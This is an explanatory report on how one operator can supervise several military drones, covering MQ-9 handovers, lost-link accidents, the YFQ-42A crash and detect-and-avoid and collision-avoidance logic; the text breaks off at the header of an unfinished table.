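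Using separate stations for takeoff and landing adds little to the crew time needed for a long flight. Suppose three MQ-9s each fly for 20 hours, including half an hour at each end with their own crew. With separate crews throughout, they need 60 crew-hours. If one crew covers all three for the middle 19 hours, the total falls to 22, a reduction of 63 percent. But if each aircraft also needs its own crew for four hours of attacks or pursuits, the total rises to 34 crew-hours, and the reduction is only 43 percent. The squadron also has to keep those extra crews available, because it can't always predict when it will need them.

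Six days later, the wing launched two small Altius-600 drones from an MQ-9 in flight. The wing added another crew member to control them, so the number of people rose along with the number of aircraft.

*Understanding AFSOC's Adaptive Airborne Enterprise*, by Givens, describes the command's plan in five phases. Crews first move to the new control system, then fly several MQ-9s at once, then mix large and small drones. Later they would control formations from mobile or remote sites and work in new units with ground troops, cyber operators and space operators. Givens, who works in the wing's public affairs office, writes that the 2023 demonstrations "successfully validated" many capabilities from the first three phases. That description is generous for the second phase, which was demonstrated in a 30-minute flight with simple manoeuvres.

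The command planned a harder demonstration for the summer of 2024. Its commander, Lieutenant General Tony Bauernfeind, wanted to use more drones, have several MQ-9s launch smaller ones, and hand control of the swarm to troops on land or at sea. In Defense One's *'Swarm pilots' will need new tactics—and entirely new training methods* (2024), he said crews would have to be on the loop instead of in it and handle "an epic level of multitasking". The command does not appear to have published results from that summer, so the 2023 flight is still the best public evidence for one crew controlling three MQ-9s.

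### How handovers work and fail

Sharing a crew adds handovers. In the December demonstration, three aircraft went to the shared crew and back, which took six handovers. If each aircraft also left the shared crew once for an attack and then returned, there would be 12 handovers.

In a typical handover, the receiving crew first sets up its station for the aircraft and establishes a link. The two crews discuss the aircraft's fuel, faults, position and the route it will fly if it loses its link. The receiving crew then matches its throttle and other controls to the aircraft's current settings. The first crew gives up control only after this is done, and the receiving crew checks that the aircraft responds. Neither crew can safely turn to something else until both are sure who has control.

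A Predator crashed into mountains in Afghanistan on 3 October 2009 while a pilot in the war zone and a pilot in the United States were transferring control of it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, investigators blamed "channelized attention", meaning that two operators had concentrated on one thing and lost track of the wider situation.

According to Air Combat Command's *ACC releases Abbreviated Accident Investigation Board Report for MQ-9A crash*, a launch and recovery crew was in control when an MQ-9A crashed in Romania on 14 July 2022, although a mission crew in South Carolina had flown it briefly. Air Force Times' *Pilot error blamed for July 2022 crash of Air Force Reaper* (2023) reports that the control systems began to malfunction shortly after takeoff and that investigators also faulted the launch crew's basic airmanship. A fault soon after takeoff can therefore occur just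 after one crew has handed control to another, and the crew must work out whether the problem is in the aircraft, the link or the control station.

Handing over a damaged aircraft can also fail because of the equipment. In November 2015, the starter-generator of an MQ-9 failed about 80 minutes into a surveillance flight. Its crew asked a nearby launch and recovery crew, which could use a direct radio link, to take over. A ground control station error followed, and the Air Force deliberately crashed the aircraft, according to Aerotech News. A plan to hand emergencies to a standby crew therefore needs a standby station that can work with the affected aircraft at short notice.

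### Who commands the new combat drones?

The developers of the CCA prototypes have automated takeoff and landing from early in testing, but their first flights were controlled differently. General Atomics operated its YFQ-42A from a ground station on its first flight, on 27 August 2025. General Atomics called this a "crawl, walk, run" approach, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril’s CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously*. Anduril flew its YFQ-44A semi-autonomously on its first flight, on 31 October. A spokesperson told Janes that an operator launched the aircraft by pressing a button and supervised the flight, and that the aircraft landed on its own.

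| | YFQ-42A | YFQ-44A |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | – | Autonomous, started by an operator on the ground |
| Takeoff | First flight operated from a ground station, later push-button takeoffs | Push-button from the first flight |
| Landing | Later push-button landings | Automatic from the first flight |
| Commands in flight | From a ground operator | From a ground operator, and from an F-22 pilot in a 2026 test |

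By February 2026, the YFQ-42A had also flown with separate mission software made by Collins Aerospace. *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (General Atomics, 2026) reports that the software was switched on from a ground console and that an operator on the ground then sent the aircraft commands for more than four hours. *Sidekick autonomy software guides YFQ-42A test mission for CCA program* (Oxford, 2026) notes that the flight used one operator for one aircraft.

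In April, the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit flew the YFQ-44A from Edwards Air Force Base. The unit's members are Air Force operators, not company engineers or test pilots. An Anduril executive told McDonald (*USAF EOU conducts experimental testing of Anduril Industries' YFQ-44A*) that, from the ground, they loaded mission plans, started the autonomous taxi and takeoff, and gave the aircraft tasks in flight. This is better evidence that ordinary units could use the system than a company flight would be, although Anduril technicians helped with maintenance.

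An F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A drone in a test announced in October 2026. The pilot sent broad instructions, and the drone's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, ExecutiveGov reports. With two or more drones, the pilot would also have to decide which one needs attention first.

A fighter pilot also cannot easily supervise several drones on the taxiway while preparing for takeoff. In the published tests, operators on the ground have handled this part. If the Air Force keeps that arrangement, the ratio of four drones per fighter pilot will apply only to the middle of the flight, as the MQ-9 ratio did. The base will still need people to launch and recover the drones, though push-button controls might let each person handle several aircraft in turn.

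### The YFQ-42A crash

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed after takeoff from an airport that General Atomics owns in the California desert. The crash destroyed the aircraft but injured nobody. The company and the Air Force found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, and flights resumed on 21 May after a software change, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026).

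The faulty autopilot was new. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), the company's president, David Alexander, says its standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties on slower aircraft that do not manoeuvre hard. The fighter version had flown only about 43. The standard autopilot's long record was therefore little evidence of how safe the new one was, and even 43 flights without a fault would have left open a failure rate of up to about one in 15, at 95 percent confidence.

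The new autopilot uses a method called non-linear inversion. It starts with the motion the aircraft should make and works backwards through a mathematical model to find the control movements that will produce it. An error in the model leads to the wrong control movements. If the software underestimated the aircraft's weight by 10 percent, it would initially command 10 percent too little lift in level flight. Without correction, the aircraft would sink about 12 metres in five seconds. A centre of gravity further back than in the model would make the nose respond more strongly than intended. General Atomics has not published the size or direction of the actual error.

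General Atomics and the Air Force have not said publicly whether a supervisor could have stopped the crash. In General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), issued on the day of the crash, a spokesman said that "established procedures and safeguards worked as intended", but he didn't explain what they were or say whether an operator had tried to intervene. The companies and the Air Force also haven't said how high the aircraft was or how long the problem lasted.

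A supervisor would have had to notice the problem in time and then get round the faulty software, which may have been just as hard. Alexander said that engineers must program the aircraft's limits on speed and manoeuvre into the autopilot, which then scales the commands it receives. If the ground operator's commands went through the same autopilot, taking manual control might not have bypassed the error. A separate backup autopilot, or an automatic check that the aircraft was responding as expected, might have worked better. An operator might also catch some errors of this kind before takeoff by comparing the software's figures for weight and balance with the fuel and equipment on board.

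Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) reports that the autopilot is separate from the mission software. The crash was therefore a failure of flight autonomy. More capable mission software would let a supervisor give fewer orders, but it would not protect against an autopilot error about the aircraft's weight.

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, the Air Force's acquisition head for fighters, called the crash an example of learning by "failing forward". It makes sense to find such faults in test flights over a desert rather than in combat. But the fault grounded every YFQ-42A for about six weeks, while the rival YFQ-44A kept flying. If an operational unit launches several drones with the same new software, it should leave enough time between takeoffs to stop the second if something goes wrong with the first.

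### What happens when the link is lost

When a drone loses its uplink, which carries the crew's commands, it typically waits for a short preset time in case the commands resume. It then flies to a holding area and circles there, following a route and altitude that the crew loaded earlier. Meanwhile, the crew tells air traffic control where it expects the aircraft to go, and tries to restore the link or use another one. If the link stays down, the aircraft eventually heads for its base, where a local crew may be able to reach it by direct radio or it may land automatically.

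An aircraft on or just above the runway can't circle while it waits for a pilot, so its software has to continue the takeoff or go around. In a 2023 accident, an MQ-9 lost its uplink as it touched down and climbed away automatically, as designed. The U.S. Air Force investigation found that the pilot did not carry out the go-around procedure and that the sensor operator did not check the throttle and pitch settings. The aircraft stalled four seconds after the link returned. The pilot then commanded full power and a steep climb, which made the stall worse, and the aircraft hit the runway 21 seconds after lifting off.

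The likely danger was that the returning link connected the aircraft to controls still set for landing. Air Force Times' *Signal loss and confusion over presence of instructor pilot* (2017) describes a similar case on 8 March 2016. A Predator's crew regained control quickly but didn't realise it, so they did not move the controls to keep the aircraft flying, and it descended into the ground. Another Predator lost its uplink during takeoff. The link returned briefly and transmitted the pilot's right rudder command, which sent the aircraft sharply across the runway, according to a U.S. Air Force investigation. The link then failed again and the aircraft ran off onto rough ground.

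Crews can also make a problem worse by cutting the link to the aircraft themselves. Investigators blamed an MQ-9 landing accident on the decision to cut the link, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In a simulator with the link left on, the aircraft still stalled and hit the runway hard, but the crew kept control until it stopped.

If only the downlink fails, the aircraft may still obey commands, but the pilot can no longer see their effects. On 2 February 2016, a Predator launch crew distracted by engine trouble lost usable downlink and did not follow the checklist. The U.S. Air Force found that their commands put the aircraft into an unrecoverable spin.

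Supervisory control could remove some of these dangers. An operator who directs a drone by waypoint has no throttle or rudder pedal to leave in the wrong position, so the aircraft need not change course when the link returns. The software can also keep the drone on its lost-link route until the operator confirms a new command. But the operator must still know which route each disconnected aircraft is flying. An operator supervising four aircraft must keep four lost-link plans up to date as weather, fuel and airspace restrictions change, even for aircraft whose links are working.

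### When one emergency takes the whole crew

An engine failure can take up all of a crew's attention even when they handle it well. Task & Purpose reports that an operator in Missouri quickly recognised a catastrophic failure on an MQ-9A on the other side of the world and ditched it in the sea. Investigators found no errors by the crew. An operator also supervising two healthy aircraft could not have given them much attention while choosing where to put down the failing one.

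During an emergency, an operator supervising three aircraft can attend to only one, which leaves the other two unattended. The drones in the earlier fan-out example can each fly alone for 240 seconds. If an emergency on one lasts 15 minutes, the other two both need help within the first four minutes and then wait at least 11 minutes for it. Aircraft on a quiet patrol might circle safely for that long, but aircraft approaching a border or following a target might not.

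The pilot of the MQ-9A in Africa had about 18 seconds to recover after the automatic takeoff. NASA's pilots took 28 to 30 seconds to move a second threatened aircraft. The tasks are different, but a delay that long would have used up all of the MQ-9A pilot's time. This is a strong reason to give each takeoff and landing an operator with nothing else to do.

If an operator is supervising three aircraft and one is damaged, a standby crew can take over either the damaged aircraft or the two healthy ones. Taking over the damaged aircraft requires only one handover, but taking over the healthy ones lets the operator who saw the problem develop keep working on it.

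Standby crews reduce the savings only slightly if many aircraft share them. Twelve MQ-9s with separate crews need 12 crews in the air at once. With one crew for every three aircraft, they need four, or five with one on standby, so the reduction falls from 67 percent to 58 percent. But the standby crew can handle only one or two emergencies at once, and a storm or jamming could cause more. Until someone is free, the remaining aircraft need a safe default, such as circling at different altitudes in reserved airspace. That keeps them apart as long as each holds its assigned altitude, but it doesn't protect them from an outside aircraft that strays into the area.

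## How do onboard systems keep autonomous aircraft apart?

A drone may leave its assigned altitude, or an outside aircraft may stray into reserved airspace. An in-loop separation system works within the drone's control loop to detect such conflicts and resolve them in time, by advising the operator or by manoeuvring the drone itself. The term does not appear to have an official definition. Standards use narrower terms, mainly "detect and avoid" and "collision avoidance".

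An operator supervising several aircraft may be too busy with one drone to act on advice about another, so it matters a great deal whether the system only advises the operator or manoeuvres the aircraft itself.

### Layers of separation

The simplest way to keep military drones apart is to plan their flights so that the aircraft never meet. Planners can reserve airspace and give each drone its own block of altitudes. Four drones circling over a town, for example, might have blocks 1,000 feet apart. This takes no sensors, no radio link and almost none of the operator's attention, so it works well when one operator supervises many drones. But a drone that descends for a better picture has to pass through the blocks below it, and whoever approves the descent has to know that those blocks are clear.

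In shared airspace, air traffic controllers do much of the work of keeping aircraft apart. *Functional Allocation Approach for Separation Assurance for Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, by Chatterji, Bulusu and colleagues, describes how a controller's software predicts the paths of two aircraft and compares them at regular intervals. If the paths come too close, the software tries different speeds, headings and altitudes until it finds a combination that avoids a conflict. The controller then gives the pilot an instruction. This works well when the controller can see both aircraft and both pilots answer promptly, but many light aircraft fly without a controller's help.

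Detect and avoid (DAA) handles aircraft that controllers are not separating and conflicts that controllers miss. It aims to keep a drone well clear of other traffic by a set margin. If the drone loses that margin, a collision avoidance system commands a last-moment manoeuvre. Formation keeping is a separate job because friendly aircraft in formation deliberately fly closer together than the other layers would allow.

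Several layers are much safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. If two layers each miss one conflict in 100 and their failures are unrelated, both will miss the same conflict one time in 10,000. But TCAS II, the collision avoidance system on most airliners, detects other aircraft by their transponders, the radio units that reply to interrogation signals. Military aircraft often have good reason to switch their transponders off, and TCAS II cannot detect them when they do. A detect-and-avoid (DAA) system then has to rely on radar or cameras.

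### How close is too close?

Pilots on board an aircraft judge by eye whether they are well clear of another, but software needs numerical thresholds. The main ones come from RTCA, an American organisation that writes standards for aviation equipment. Its current standard is *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Detect and Avoid (DAA) Systems* (2022), also called DO-365C. *RTCA Detect and Avoid Phase 2* (Serres, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a safety analysis by MIT Lincoln Laboratory for NASA, gives the thresholds from the 2021 edition, DO-365B.

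| Situation | Predicted horizontal miss distance | Current vertical distance | Time threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| In cruise, other aircraft has a working transponder | 4,000 feet | 450 feet | 35 seconds |
| In cruise, other aircraft has none | 2,200 feet | 450 feet | None |
| Near an airport | 1,500 feet | 450 feet | None |

A drone is no longer well clear when it is below every threshold in the row at once. In a near mid-air collision, the aircraft are much closer, less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet vertically. Serres and colleagues count near collisions instead of actual collisions so they don't have to model the exact shape of each aircraft.

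The time threshold uses a quantity called modified tau. For two aircraft at a horizontal distance r, closing at a speed v, it is:

τ = (r² − D²) / (r × v)

D is 4,000 feet here. When the aircraft are far apart, τ is almost the same as the distance divided by the closing speed, which is roughly the time until they meet. The D² term makes τ zero at 4,000 feet or closer, so two aircraft drifting together very slowly still fall below the τ threshold.

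This makes the protected area grow with speed. Two aircraft flying head-on at the same altitude stop being well clear at 2.1 nautical miles apart when closing at 200 knots, and at 9.8 nautical miles when closing at 1,000 knots.

A radar that has to find aircraft without transponders may not detect them that far away, which helps explain why the standard drops the time threshold for them. In *An Examination of Two Non-Cooperative Detect and Avoid Well Clear Definitions*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues compared two definitions of "well clear" in a simulation with 12 military-trained drone pilots and a radar range of 3.5 nautical miles. One used a 2,000-foot miss distance and a 15-second time threshold, and the other used a fixed 2,200 feet with no time threshold. Pilots had an average of 53 seconds' notice before they would lose separation under the fixed distance, compared with 46 seconds under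 the other definition. The fixed distance gave more notice because its boundary is smaller, so the other aircraft may be closer when the drone crosses it.

### From detection to the return to route

A detect-and-avoid (DAA) system first senses other aircraft. It can receive their transponder broadcasts from furthest away, and Serres and colleagues model reception out to 20 nautical miles. The airborne radars they model detect a large aircraft straight ahead at between 3.4 and 6.0 nautical miles, depending on the size of the radar. The radars cover 110 degrees to either side, but their range is shorter near the edges. The most powerful one detects a small aircraft at 5.1 nautical miles in front but only 0.8 near the edge of its view.

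A camera has a shorter range than radar, 2.5 nautical miles in the same model, but it measures direction precisely. At that distance, its typical bearing error shifts the other aircraft's apparent position sideways by about 15 feet, compared with about 530 feet for a radar's one-degree error at 5 nautical miles. Radar complements the camera because it measures distance well, which cameras do poorly. A camera also emits no signal an enemy could detect. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Technologies that separate crewed and uncrewed aircraft* notes that radar tends to degrade gradually in bad conditions, while a camera system can fail abruptly.

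Tracking software then combines successive detections into an estimate of the other aircraft's position and motion. The tracker in the Lincoln Laboratory simulation uses whichever sensor has the smallest expected position error. A single detection could be a bird or electronic noise, so the simulated system needs two positive results in four checks before it raises an alert. This prevents some false alarms but slightly delays alerts.

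The system then predicts whether the tracks will bring the aircraft too close. NASA's DAIDALUS, the standard's reference software, extends the other aircraft's present course without accounting for what its pilot may intend. Chatterji and colleagues describe a more cautious method for aircraft that have left their planned route. It predicts two paths for each aircraft, one continuing straight ahead and one rejoining the route, so two such aircraft give four combinations to check. Checking more combinations catches more real conflicts but also produces more false alerts, triggered by manoeuvres the aircraft would not have made.

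If the prediction shows a conflict, the operator gets an alert. In the simulation by Monk and colleagues, a yellow alert appeared when the drone was predicted to lose separation within 60 seconds, which left the pilot time to ask a controller before turning. A red alert appeared at 30 seconds and meant the pilot should manoeuvre at once and inform the controller afterwards.

The display also marks the headings and altitudes that would lead to a conflict, and the pilot chooses any of the others. Rorie and Fern explain in *An Interoperability Concept for Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Systems* that early versions of this display became useless once the drone could no longer stay well clear, because every option turned red. Researchers then added a narrow band of recommended headings or altitudes that would take the aircraft as far apart as possible.

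Last, the drone has to return to its route. Turning back too early can cause a second conflict, as happened in NASA's 2019 pilot study. Serres and colleagues leave the return out of their pilot model.

### How ACAS X picks a manoeuvre

TCAS II follows rules that engineers wrote by hand, such as ordering a climb when the time to closest approach falls below a threshold. ACAS X, a newer family of collision avoidance systems, instead compares the expected penalty of each possible manoeuvre. Engineers start with a model that assigns probabilities to how an aircraft might move next. For example, an aircraft in level flight will probably stay level for the next second, but it may start to climb or descend.

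They then assign costs. A near collision costs a great deal, and an alert costs a little, because needless alerts disturb traffic and teach pilots to ignore the system. Reversing an earlier order has a cost too. For each situation s and manoeuvre a, the computer works out:

J(s) = minimum over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′) ]

C is the immediate cost of the manoeuvre, P is the probability that it leads to a new situation s′, and J is the lowest expected cost from a situation onwards. The calculation starts at the moment of closest approach, where the outcome is known, and works backwards one step at a time.

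An example with invented numbers shows why the system may wait before ordering a climb. Suppose it assigns a penalty of 10,000 points to a near collision and 20 points to an order to climb. Forty seconds before closest approach, an immediate climb would leave a 0.1 percent chance of a near collision, for an expected penalty of 20 + 10, or 30 points. If the system waits ten seconds, there is a 90 percent chance that the other aircraft will have turned away and no climb will be needed. Otherwise the drone has to climb late, with a 1 percent chance of a near collision and an expected penalty of 20 + 100, or 120 points. The expected penalty for waiting is therefore 10 percent of 120, or 12 points, so the system waits.

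At 30 seconds the conflict is still there, and climbing now carries a penalty of 120 points. If the system waits until 20 seconds, there is an even chance that no climb will be needed. If one is still needed, the risk will be 3 percent and the penalty 320 points. The expected penalty for waiting is therefore 160 points, more than the penalty for climbing now, so the system orders the climb.

Doing this calculation for every possible encounter would take far too long in flight, so engineers do it beforehand and store the results in a table, which the aircraft's computer checks about once a second. Sensor errors make it uncertain which entry applies. If the track suggests a 70 percent chance that the other aircraft is level and a 30 percent chance that it is climbing, the computer weights each manoeuvre's penalties by those chances and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest average penalty.

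The table's quality depends on the model of motion and the penalties used to build it. If engineers raise the penalty for an alert, pilots get fewer alerts but the risk of collision rises. A model built from civil traffic may predict a fighter's movements badly, because a fighter can turn much harder and may not be trying to avoid anyone.

### Turning as well as climbing

ACAS Xu is the version for large drones. *An introduction to ACAS Xu and the challenges ahead* explains that ACAS Xu has the same foundations as ACAS Xa, the version for crewed aircraft, but adds horizontal manoeuvres and its own rules for identifying threats. TCAS II can only order a climb or descent, whereas ACAS Xu can order a turn, a change of altitude or both together. NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Integration in the National Airspace System (NAS) Project* calls the combination a "blended" advisory.

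Turns matter because many drones climb slowly. The smallest drone that Serres and colleagues model climbs at 500 feet per minute, so in 20 seconds it gains about 170 feet. But it can turn at 7 degrees per second, so at 100 knots it could turn 45 degrees and be about 2,000 feet to the side of its old course in the same 20 seconds.

Horizontal manoeuvres make the table much larger. A table with five variables of 20 values each has 3.2 million entries, and one with ten such variables has about 10 trillion. ACAS Xu therefore has separate vertical and horizontal logic. It also uses sensors other than transponders. *ENHANCED DETECT AND AVOID SYSTEMS FOR UNMANNED VEHICLES*, from the European air traffic research partnership SESAR JU, lists cameras and infrared sensors among the sources for ACAS Xu and a European equivalent.

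When two aircraft manoeuvre to avoid each other, they must not choose the same direction. TCAS II and ACAS Xu exchange messages by transponder so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. A DAA display does not exchange these messages. Rorie and Fern point out that it could recommend a climb just before TCAS II ordered a descent, and a pilot who had already started to climb might ignore the order. Their design removes the DAA system's vertical guidance in such cases. ACAS Xu reduces the problem by combining DAA guidance and collision avoidance in one system.

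### Automatic systems on fighters

Software has more authority to take the controls in fighters than in airliners. The US Air Force has used an automatic ground collision avoidance system on F-16s since 2014. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path is about to touch the ground, the system flies that maneuver and returns control to the pilot.

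The system waits until the last possible moment because fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose. At 500 knots in a 45-degree dive, a 5g pull-up takes about five seconds and 1,600 feet of altitude. A system that acted 20 seconds early would interrupt ordinary attacks, and pilots would switch it off. A pilot who has lost consciousness could not respond to a warning.

The Air Force has tested automatic air collision avoidance on F-16s. Each fighter works out an escape manoeuvre and sends its planned path to the others by data link. If two escape paths are about to come too close, both aircraft fly their manoeuvres automatically. This needs no operator, so it would suit drones, but it works best when every aircraft has the same system and a working link. If an intruder lacks the system, the fighter has to predict the intruder's escape path from its own sensors.

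### Keeping formation

A drone in formation holds a set position relative to a leader, perhaps 1,000 feet to the right and 500 feet behind. The leader sends its position and velocity by data link. The drone's software compares its actual position relative to the leader with its assigned one, then adjusts speed and heading to correct the difference. The software also needs early notice of the leader's turns, because a drone on the outside of a turn has farther to fly.

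Position reports designed for ordinary traffic are too imprecise for aircraft flying close together. Serres and colleagues model these reports with a typical horizontal error of about 250 feet per aircraft, which hardly matters when aircraft are 4,000 feet apart but is a large part of a 1,000-foot gap. Two aircraft that use the same satellites share many of the same errors, so comparing their raw satellite measurements gives a much more accurate estimate of the distance between them.

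Close formation also conflicts with DAA. Two drones flying 1,000 feet apart at the same altitude are well inside the 4,000-foot limit, so a standard system would sound an alert for the whole flight. Having the system ignore members of the formation would prevent these alerts, but the system would then also fail to respond if one of them developed a fault and drifted towards its neighbour. A formation therefore needs its own minimum distances, and a plan for separating if the data link fails, such as having each drone turn to a different heading and move to its own altitude block.

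A control barrier function can enforce a minimum distance between aircraft by limiting how fast they use up any distance beyond that minimum. Suppose drones must stay 500 feet apart and may close at no more than a tenth of the spare distance each second. At 1,500 feet apart, they have 1,000 feet to spare and may close at 100 feet per second, but at 600 feet they may close at only 10. The software changes a drone's commands only when they would break the rule, and then as little as possible. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air, so its rule must also allow for the room it needs to turn.

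Carnegie Mellon University used this method in ViSafe, a camera-based system from 2025. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that ViSafe kept aircraft apart at closing speeds of about 90 miles per hour (78 knots). Two jets flying towards each other can close more than ten times as fast.

Civil standards give little guidance on how drones should avoid each other. ASTM (2025), an international standards body, sets safety thresholds for encounters between a drone and a crewed aircraft. For encounters between two drones, it defines how to measure the risk but leaves the thresholds to later work. The Lincoln Laboratory study also covers only encounters between two aircraft. If an airliner crosses the path of four drones in formation, each drone could choose a manoeuvre that avoids the airliner and still turn into its neighbour.

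### Thirty-six seconds

Much of collision avoidance has to happen on board because there is little time to react. If a combat drone and another jet fly straight at each other at 500 knots each, they close at 1,000 knots. If the drone detects the other jet 10 nautical miles away, they will meet 36 seconds later.

Most of the delay estimates here come from Serres and colleagues. They allow a total of 6 seconds for sensing, tracking, processing, display and a one-second link delay in each direction. The pilot in their model takes an average of 8 seconds to respond to a warning. Turning at 3 degrees per second, the drone then needs about 10 seconds to move 2,200 feet to the side. That leaves 12 seconds to spare, and asking a controller first would use an average of 11 of them.

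The operator may first have to deal with another threatened drone, which took pilots about 17 seconds in NASA's 2019 study. The table compares an operator's response with and without that wait to a drone that manoeuvres by itself.

| Seconds | Operator free | Operator busy with another drone | Drone acts by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection until the aircraft meet | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Wait for the operator | 0 | 17 | 0 |
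| Sensing, processing and links | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Operator's response | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Turn | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Left over | 12 | −5 | 22 |

These are averages, and some pilots take much longer. If response times vary as they do in the Lincoln Laboratory model, an operator who is not busy would respond too late to gain the full 2,200 feet about 4 percent of the time. An operator who first spent 17 seconds on another drone would be too late about 82 percent of the time. A turn that only avoids a near mid-air collision takes about half as long, but the busy operator would still be too late about 40 percent of the time, unless the other pilot maneuvered or the aircraft were at different altitudes.

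A detection range of 10 nautical miles is optimistic for an aircraft without a working transponder. The best radar in the study detects a large one at 6.0 nautical miles, which leaves under 22 seconds at this closing speed. Even an operator who wasn't busy would then respond more than 2 seconds too late, while a drone acting by itself would have about 7 seconds to spare. If the other jet had a working transponder, the drone might detect it at 20 nautical miles and have 72 seconds. But under the 35-second rule, the drone would no longer be well clear after only 37 seconds.

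Flying slower helps, but less than the difference in speed suggests. A 200-knot drone that detects a 170-knot aircraft at 4.6 nautical miles has 45 seconds to avoid it. The drone needs about 16 of those seconds to move 2,200 feet sideways, longer than a faster drone would, because it covers less ground in the turn. An operator who is free to respond has about 14 seconds to spare, so a 17-second wait for a busy operator is still too long.

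### Why a higher ratio moves the decision on board

*A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy*, a NASA paper on civil cargo drones by Sakakeeny and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion without assigning times. It divides separation into four tasks: gathering information, judging whether there is a problem, planning a solution and carrying it out. Who should have the main authority for these tasks depends on how soon the conflict will happen, how many drones each pilot has and whether the link is working. The table shows who has the main role in judging the conflict and planning a solution. The aircraft always carries out the manoeuvre.

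| | Conflict far ahead | Conflict closer | Conflict imminent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pilot per drone | Air traffic controller | Pilot | Drone |
| Several drones per pilot | Pilot, with software's help | Ground station software | Drone |
| Link lost | Drone | Drone | Drone |

When each pilot flies one drone, the air traffic controller has time to resolve distant conflicts, the pilot handles closer ones, and the drone acts alone only when nobody else can react. When a pilot has several drones, responsibility for avoiding conflicts shifts towards the aircraft sooner. The controller can't rely on a quick answer from a pilot who may be talking to someone else, so Sakakeeny and colleagues suggest that the pilot's side should be responsible for keeping the drones away from other traffic. Software in the ground station handles the closer conflicts, because the pilot is too busy to handle those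 as well.

The framework's weakest part is that it gives distant conflicts to the busiest person. Sakakeeny and colleagues suggest that digital messages could ease the load of talking to several controllers. If a controller's instructions went straight to the ground station's software, the controller might be able to keep the job of handling distant conflicts. The framework is also a reasoned proposal that the paper does not test with pilots or aircraft.

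The bottom row of the table matters most for military drones, because ground station software can steer a drone only through a working link, and an enemy will try to jam it. If the avoidance software runs on the ground, every jammed drone loses it at once, just when the operator is busiest. If the drones must be able to keep themselves apart when jammed, there is a good case for letting them do so all the time, with the ground station adding information while the link works.

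### Advice, consent or automatic execution

A detect-and-avoid (DAA) system can involve its operator in an avoidance manoeuvre in different ways. It can advise the operator by showing which headings are safe, and the operator then picks one. This takes the most time, but it lets the operator use what they know, for example that the drone should not cross a border to the left, or that the approaching aircraft is a tanker it is supposed to meet.

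If the system needs the operator's consent, it picks the manoeuvre and the operator only has to approve it. This reduces thinking time but not the link delay or the wait. If approval in the 36-second example took 3 seconds instead of 8, the busy operator would finish just as time ran out. The operator also has to approve a turn for a drone they have not looked at for several minutes. They may well do so without checking, in which case the delay adds very little safety.

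With automatic execution, the drone manoeuvres and informs the operator. Crewed aircraft already come close to this with TCAS II, because pilots are expected to act within five seconds on its orders to climb or descend. An operator with four drones cannot guarantee to respond that quickly, so automatic execution is the only one of these methods that still works when the operator is busy.

When avoidance manoeuvres are executed automatically, a false alert that would have been a nuisance on a display turns the aircraft, which may lose sight of its target or enter another drone's altitude block. Afterwards, the operator still has to find out why the drone moved, tell the controller and check that the mission can continue. If that takes a minute, each manoeuvre takes about as much attention as any other request for help, but the operator can deal with it after the danger has passed.

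A sensible compromise is for the onboard system to advise the operator while there is plenty of time and act automatically when there is not. It might advise an operator with one drone until 20 seconds before the last safe moment to turn, and an operator with five until 40 seconds before. After that, the drone would act whether or not the operator had answered.

Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that some designs switch from manoeuvring the aircraft back to alerting a human when uncertain sensor data lowers the software's confidence below a threshold. This is reasonable for a crewed aircraft, whose pilot can look out of the window, but a remote operator has only the same uncertain data. If bad weather or jamming lowers confidence on several drones at once, the operator will have to keep all of them apart.

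## How well do separation systems work, and where do they fail?

In civil simulations, separation systems prevent most near collisions when the other aircraft reports its position and someone responds within a few seconds. There is much less evidence about military flying, where nearby aircraft may not report their positions, an enemy may jam the drone's navigation, and the person responding may also be supervising three other drones.

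### The risk ratio

Engineers usually express how well such a system works as a risk ratio, which is the chance of a near collision with the system divided by the chance without it. Suppose a simulation runs 10,000 encounters in which neither aircraft reacts, and 200 of them end in a near collision. When the same encounters are run with the system on, the drone avoids 185 of those 200 near collisions but causes five new ones by turning towards aircraft it would otherwise have missed. That leaves 20 near collisions, so the risk ratio is 20 / 200, or 0.10. A ratio of 1 would mean the system made no difference to the risk, and a higher ratio would mean it increased the risk.

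Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* counts near collisions, while NASA's *NAS-wide Encounter Rate Evaluation using Historical Radar Data* counts actual collisions. Two ratios are comparable only if they are based on the same event in similar encounters.

A low ratio also doesn't guarantee few collisions, because it leaves out how often aircraft meet. If a drone has one encounter every ten flight hours, and one encounter in 1,000 would end in a near collision without a system, the drone would have one near collision every 10,000 hours. A system with a ratio of 0.10 would reduce that to one every 100,000 hours. Regulators can start from the accident rate they will accept and calculate the ratio a system needs.

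The NASA researchers estimated how often aircraft meet by combining 21 days of American air defence radar tracks from 2012 with about 20,000 simulated drone flights per day. They removed military formations, which would have distorted the count, and ignored encounters between two drones. Both choices make sense for civil rules, but they exclude the cases that matter most when one person supervises several military aircraft.

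### Published values

The table gives ratios from two standards and one experiment. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, sets maximum ratios for systems such as TCAS II on crewed aircraft. ASTM's maximums come from the 2023 edition of its standard for small civil drones. The last row is calculated from NASA's 2019 study of pilots with one, three and five simulated MQ-9s.

| Case | Who makes the manoeuvre | Event counted | Ratio |
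|---|---|---|---|
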